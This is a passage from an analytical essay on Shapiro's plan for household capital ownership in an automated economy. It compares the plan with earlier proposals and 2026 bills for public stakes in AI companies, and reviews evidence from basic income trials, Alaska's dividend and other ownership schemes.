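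He points out that Alaska's constitution already protects the fund's principal. That stops politicians from spending the fund but not from keeping the dividend small, so a national version would need to protect the payout rule too. In the same interview, Shapiro said that a constitution could protect a basic income in the same way. This weakens his case for preferring dividends, because the two would then be equally secure, whether or not that protection holds.

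Voting shares would give households a say in how companies are run, which a basic income can't, but Shapiro's cap limits that say. He speaks of households having "potentially a controlling voice", yet a fund with 10 percent of the votes loses whenever the other owners agree. To gain control, households would need much larger holdings through their own accounts and employee trusts. Votes also give people less leverage than strikes. A few hundred dockworkers can close a port by walking out, while its small shareholders would have to win a majority vote to close it. Shapiro would also give some votes to the state, which returns part of the power to an institution he distrusts.

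Shares that people own outright are the best protection in his plan, because a government would have to seize or heavily tax millions of private accounts to take them back. Their weakness is that owners can sell them. Many Russians quickly sold the privatization vouchers they received in 1992, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also make the shares more like a government benefit.

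### Earlier plans

Others proposed most parts of this programme before Shapiro did. Louis Kelso, the American lawyer who devised the employee stock ownership plan, wrote *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958) with the philosopher Mortimer Adler. The British economist James Meade set out his ideas in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) and *Agathotopia* (1989). Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, defended basic income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), and the left-wing theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for a world without work in *Inventing the Future* (2015). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*.

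| Plan | Who owns the capital | Who pays | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Households and public funds, alongside existing owners | Companies, through shares and taxes on automation | Income and bargaining power without wages |
| Kelso | Workers, as individuals | Companies, out of future profits | To let workers earn as owners |
| Meade | The state and private owners, about half each | Taxpayers at first, then the state's investments | Equality within a market economy |
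| Van Parijs | Mostly private owners | Taxpayers, including people with good jobs | Freedom to live as one chooses |
| Srnicek and Williams | No detailed plan | Taxpayers, especially the rich and polluters | Less work and less dependence on employers |
| Altman | Private owners, including every adult | Large companies and landowners | To share AI's gains without slowing growth |

Kelso's reasoning is the closest to Shapiro's. He thought that machines already did most of the producing, so workers had to own them. Under his method, workers can acquire capital without saving first, because a trust borrows money to buy shares for them and the company repays the loan from its profits. Shapiro adds a public fund and a basic income, which reach people who have no employer.

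In 1964 Meade imagined the outcome that Shapiro calls techno-feudalism, an automated economy where a few owners took nearly all the income and many other people worked as their servants. By 1989 he wanted the state to own about half of the country's capital without managing the companies, and to pay everyone a social dividend from the returns. That stake is close to the 51 percent in the table of payouts above, so it fits a full basic income much better than Shapiro's does.

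Van Parijs thinks a just society should pay the highest basic income it can sustain, even to people who would rather surf than work. His argument does not depend on wages disappearing. Part of the money would come from taxing people with good jobs, which he regards as scarce assets. That revenue would disappear in a post-labor economy, which is why Shapiro has to tax capital. Van Parijs also prefers regular payments to a lump sum, partly so that people can't squander their freedom while they are young. The same concern applies to Shapiro's capital accounts.

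Srnicek and Williams share the goal of Labor Zero but disagree with Shapiro about how a basic income affects workers' power. They argue that it strengthens workers, because people who can live without a job can refuse a bad one. Shapiro thinks it makes workers dependent. Both could be right at different times, because a basic income helps workers bargain only as long as employers need them.

Altman's fund would pay far more than Shapiro's. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash, and every adult would receive a portion of both. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that companies and land roughly doubled in value. The sum is large because he distributes the tax itself instead of a small return on a stake, and because the tax never ends.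 Applied to companies worth $20 trillion, the share tax alone would provide almost $1,500 per person a year, six times Shapiro's $235. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment, but his was meant to stop voters from raising the tax too far.

Rudolf Laine, who writes about the social effects of AI, makes the same argument about leverage but is more pessimistic about the remedy. He expects AI to make money more powerful while states and companies lose their reasons to care about people. He doubts that societies will choose to reduce wealth inequality, because the great reductions of the past came from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. If he is right, people need to secure their share while they still have bargaining power. That is a problem for Shapiro's timetable, in which companies take ten years to build a 10 percent stake and new accounts take decades to grow.

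Shapiro's plan is new mostly in how it combines ideas. He judges each source of income by who could take it away, spreads those sources across several levels of government and many kinds of property, and wants to measure the result county by county.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Politicians took up the idea of public ownership of AI companies in 2026. The Chinese journalist 鲍 (Bao) reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April, and that President Trump said in June that he was open to giving the public a stake in the leading AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*, Vice President Vance described a preference for "pre-distribution" over cash. Shapiro uses the same word for spreading ownership in advance. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders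 wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for such stakes.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan on 18 June. His bill would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax, on the grounds that AI builds on humanity's collective knowledge. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office puts the first dividend at over $1,000 a person, from a 5 percent payout. That is more than four times the $235 from a stake like Shapiro's, but only about a twelfth of a year's basic income at $1,000 a month.

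Sanders's fund would have the votes that Shapiro's lacks, but a seven-member commission would cast them instead of households. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list that Congress provides. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, objected to public stakes in general, warning that they would merge state and corporate power and could lead to mass surveillance. Shapiro's argument against depending on government supports part of that objection.

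The bill would apply to AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But 69 percent of respondents in a July survey supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

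Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are a poor fit for such a fund because they differ greatly from the industries that usually finance one. An oil fund can put income from a single resource into a broad mix of investments, while a fund made up of AI shares depends on one industry. That concentration has an advantage for Shapiro's purposes, because AI shares should do best in the future where wages do worst.

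## Results of basic income trials and existing ownership schemes

In Shapiro's plan, a basic income supports households while they build up capital, and he believes trials have shown that it works. In July 2025 he called their results "unambiguous" and listed higher employment first among the benefits, followed by higher graduation rates and fewer hospital visits. Several trials helped recipients, but in the most reliable one, recipients worked less.

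### Three trials

Shapiro's first example is SEED, a project in Stockton, California, that paid 125 people $500 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the OpenResearch study, a much larger trial in Illinois and Texas that Sam Altman helped fund. A German trial paid the most relative to income. About 140,000 private donors financed it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its effect on work. All three trials chose recipients at random.

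| | Stockton | OpenResearch | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $500 a month | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Length | Two years, from February 2019 | Three years | Three years, from June 2021 |
| Recipients | 125 | 1,000 | 107 in the analysis, of 122 paid |
| Comparison group | 200 people | 2,000 people, paid $50 a month | 1,580 people |
| Participants | Residents of Stockton | Low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | Adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and were not unemployed |
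| Effect on work | Full-time work rose 7 points more than in the comparison group after a year | Labor market participation fell by 3.9 points | No change in employment, within 5 points either way |

In Stockton, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 percent in the first year, while the comparison group's share rose from 32 to 37 percent, according to SEED's *Employment*. The recipients' gain was seven points larger, or about nine people in a group of 125, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The pandemic disrupted the second year. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2023), which funded the evaluation, reports that differences between the groups were statistically significant in the first year but not in the second.

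OpenResearch recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Household income from other sources was about 29 cents lower for every dollar received. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and they did not end up in better jobs. The trial did not find the higher graduation rates that Shapiro mentions, although younger recipients may have pursued more education.

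The German trial had only 107 recipients, so although it seems to contradict this, it cannot rule out a fall in employment as large as the American one. Hours worked fell by about 1.3 a week, similar to the American fall, partly because some recipients switched to part-time work. The German participants also differed from the American ones in that they had no partner at home whose earnings they could rely on, and none were unemployed when the trial began. The Stockton trial is harder to compare with either because its headline result counts only full-time jobs.

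Shapiro could point to many other American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists 122 since 2017. Thirty of them assigned people at random and published employment results. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points, but results in individual trials ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half of these trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average dropout rate was 37 percent in those where it could be determined. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

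The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The project, an advocacy group that helped fund the Stockton trial, reviewed more than 40 pilots and found that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 percent of them. That figure counts small and large pilots equally. A rise among recipients is also weak evidence without a comparison group, since full-time work in Stockton increased among people who received nothing.

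The best evidence therefore points to a small reduction in work. This contradicts Shapiro's statement but does little to undermine his programme, which aims to free people from having to work. The reduction is also much smaller than the mass withdrawal many people feared. According to WU Vienna, both the public and academic experts greatly overestimated how much the German recipients would reduce their work.

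### What the trials leave out

Someone who quits a job during a three-year trial has to find another when the payments stop. A permanent income could therefore reduce work by more than the trials suggest. A national scheme could also change wages, rents and prices, which a trial with 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million cannot do. Employers might have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs, for example, and landlords might raise rents. Outside money paid for the trials, so nobody's taxes had to rise. Corinth and Mayhew add that even the best American trials took place during the pandemic or soon after it.

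For Shapiro's purposes, the biggest limitation of the trials is that recipients could still earn wages. Households in the OpenResearch trial had an average income of $29,900 before it began, and the payments added $12,000 a year. The trials therefore show how people use a supplement to their earnings, but Shapiro needs to know how they would live with hardly any earnings.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund avoids some of these limits because its dividend goes to every eligible resident and has no end date. Voters created the fund in 1976 to save some of the state's oil wealth, and it has paid dividends since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, as Bohrer (2025) reported in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*. Shapiro gives it as $1,702, but that was the 2024 payment, which included $298 of one-time energy relief according to the Alaska Department of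 Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024).

In 2026 residents received $1,200. Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent reports that the extra $200 came from unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war, and that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. The payment rose from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. A household without wages would struggle to plan around payments that vary this much.

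Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment and raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' spending creates local jobs, which offsets any tendency to work less. A small trial could not detect that effect. But the dividend for all of 2025 was no more than an OpenResearch recipient got in a month, so the Alaska findings offer little guidance on the effects of a payment people could live on.

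Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend is more informative about whether politicians will leave a payment alone. In 2016 the legislature followed a formula that had been law for over three decades and set aside about $1.36 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, so each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the legislature to guarantee the money without approving it each year.

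They lost in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, so that lawmakers keep control of spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the oil and mineral revenue that goes into the fund, and it protects the principal, but the Alaska Supreme Court found no exception for the income the fund earns. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

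Lawmakers have since abandoned the formula, which Bohrer reports would have paid about $3,800 per person in 2025. They argued that the state could afford only $1,000 per person while also increasing school funding and limiting withdrawals from savings. Paying the formula amount to 600,000 people would have cost about $1.7 billion more.

Shapiro wants a national fund with the same protection for its principal as Alaska's fund, where that protection has worked. Alaska's fund held $83 billion in 2025, or about $112,000 per resident. That is nineteen times what Shapiro's 10 percent stake would be worth per American if the companies were worth $20 trillion. But the protection did not extend to the dividend, which paid each recipient less than 1 percent of the $112,000 per resident.

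If a constitution fixed the payout too, a fall in public revenue would force deeper cuts to schools and other services, or higher taxes. Households without wages might prefer a fixed payout, although they would also need the services. Alaska's dividend has survived for more than four decades, which gives some reassurance about payments that depend on politicians.

### Ownership schemes elsewhere

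Other schemes give people a more direct claim on assets than Alaska's does, or no individual claim at all.

| Scheme | Who owns the assets | Who receives the returns | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | The state | The state budget | About $2 trillion at the end of 2025 |
| British employee ownership trusts | A trust, on behalf of a company's staff | Current employees, mainly through bonuses | Depends on profits; up to £3,600 a year is free of income tax |
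| Connecticut's baby bonds | The state, until the recipient claims the money between 18 and 30 | Children whose births the state's Medicaid program covered | $3,200 invested at birth |
| Trump Accounts | The child | The child, from age 18 | $1,000 from the federal government for children born from 2025 to 2028, plus any private contributions |

Norway's fund is worth over $350,000 per Norwegian but pays no dividends. Under a spending guideline, the government uses about 3 percent of the fund a year on average, or more than $10,000 per person, to help pay for public services. Shapiro classes such services as transfers, so by his categories the fund gives Norwegians no capital income. Ordinary law and broad agreement among the parties have protected the fund from the raids he fears, which suggests that political habits can matter as much as a constitution.

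British employee ownership trusts have a different weakness, because workers don't hold shares they can take with them and normally lose their claim when they leave the company. If a machine replaces them, the returns go to the colleagues who remain. For workers to accept automation, as Shapiro hopes they will, they would need shares that they keep after losing their jobs.

Connecticut's baby bonds and the Trump Accounts eventually belong to individuals, but they are small. If investments earn 5 percent a year above inflation, Connecticut's $3,200 grows to about $7,700 in 18 years and the federal $1,000 to about $2,400. Withdrawing 4 percent a year would then provide about $310 a year from the Connecticut money and $95 from the federal money. Connecticut limits the money to uses such as education, buying a home or starting a business, which suit a lump sum better than small yearly withdrawals.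 In his July 2026 interview, Shapiro said he did not think the Trump Accounts were enough unless they were well designed and protected. Even then, they would need to be far larger to replace wages.

### Cost and incentives

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the usual objection that basic income costs too much in a 2019 essay, *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea*. Paying every American $1,000 a month would have cost nearly as much as the federal budget at the time. He would rather give more to people who need it, for example through a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings and tapers off as they earn more.

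Supporters reply that the total exaggerates the burden. If a well-paid worker receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax, the government loses nothing. A basic income with suitable taxes can leave everyone with the same amount as a negative income tax would. This addresses the complaint about giving money to the rich, but tax rates would still have to be high, which could discourage work and investment.

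The trials provide evidence on a narrower part of the cost, the revenue lost if recipients work less. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the German recipients' shorter hours reduced tax and social insurance revenue by about 7.5 percent of the amount paid out, though the true figure could be zero. The Frankfurt School, a business school involved in the research, contrasts the results with assumptions that employment could fall by as much as 27 percent. If Shapiro is right about automation, people working less would matter even less, because machines would produce most of the output.

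In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson also object that basic income treats a society of a few productive innovators and many dependents as inevitable. They want governments to steer technology toward tools that make workers more useful, and to strengthen workers' bargaining power. Shapiro's best reply is that steering works only while people can do something machines can't do more cheaply. As long as they can, Acemoglu's approach has the advantage of preserving the leverage that Shapiro fears workers will lose.

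### Dignity and life without jobs

Autor's objection would remain even if the money were available. He studied the American factory towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports after 2001. In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, he says, "You cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check." He cites research by his colleague Amy Finkelstein, who linked factory job losses to higher mortality among non-elderly men but found no such link for other job losses.

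That contrast suggests the harm depends on the job. The factory jobs offered steady hours, good pay and long-term prospects, and Autor says nothing comparable was available nearby. Those workers lost status as well as income, and the income was never fully replaced, so their experience can't show how much harm would have remained if it had been. But it gives reason to doubt that people will adjust simply because many of their neighbors are also out of work.

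Most people now count as contributors, through their work and taxes, as well as claimants. Autor also worries that they would be only claimants if labor lost its value. He calls the politics of that "a nightmare", though he doesn't consider it the most likely outcome. Shapiro would answer that shareholders have a right to their income. It is less certain whether people would regard someone who received shares at birth as a contributor.

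Shapiro agrees that money alone is not enough. In his July 2025 essay he warns that idleness could lead to despair and says people need "reciprocal indispensability", the feeling that others depend on them. He imagines days of reading, gardening, volunteering in schools, family meals and local sports. People would have more time to raise children, mentor the young and take part in citizens' assemblies, and society would give status to kindness and wisdom instead of job titles.

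These activities would more plausibly fill people's time than make them indispensable. Shapiro presents caregiving as a source of purpose, but in the same essay he expects robots to take over childcare. A parent or friend can still matter in a way no machine does, but a volunteer whose work a robot could do better may feel less needed. His historical examples, Roman patrons and the Victorian gentry, also had wealth and authority over other people, which most workers who lost their jobs would not have.

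The trials give mixed hints about what people do with more money and time. German recipients reported greater life satisfaction and better mental health, and about 3 percent more of them enrolled in training or education. In the OpenResearch study, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level, and Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small changes in the time recipients spent on childcare or self-improvement. Most participants in both trials still had jobs, though, and how people use an extra hour or two a week gives little idea of how they would use forty extra hours.
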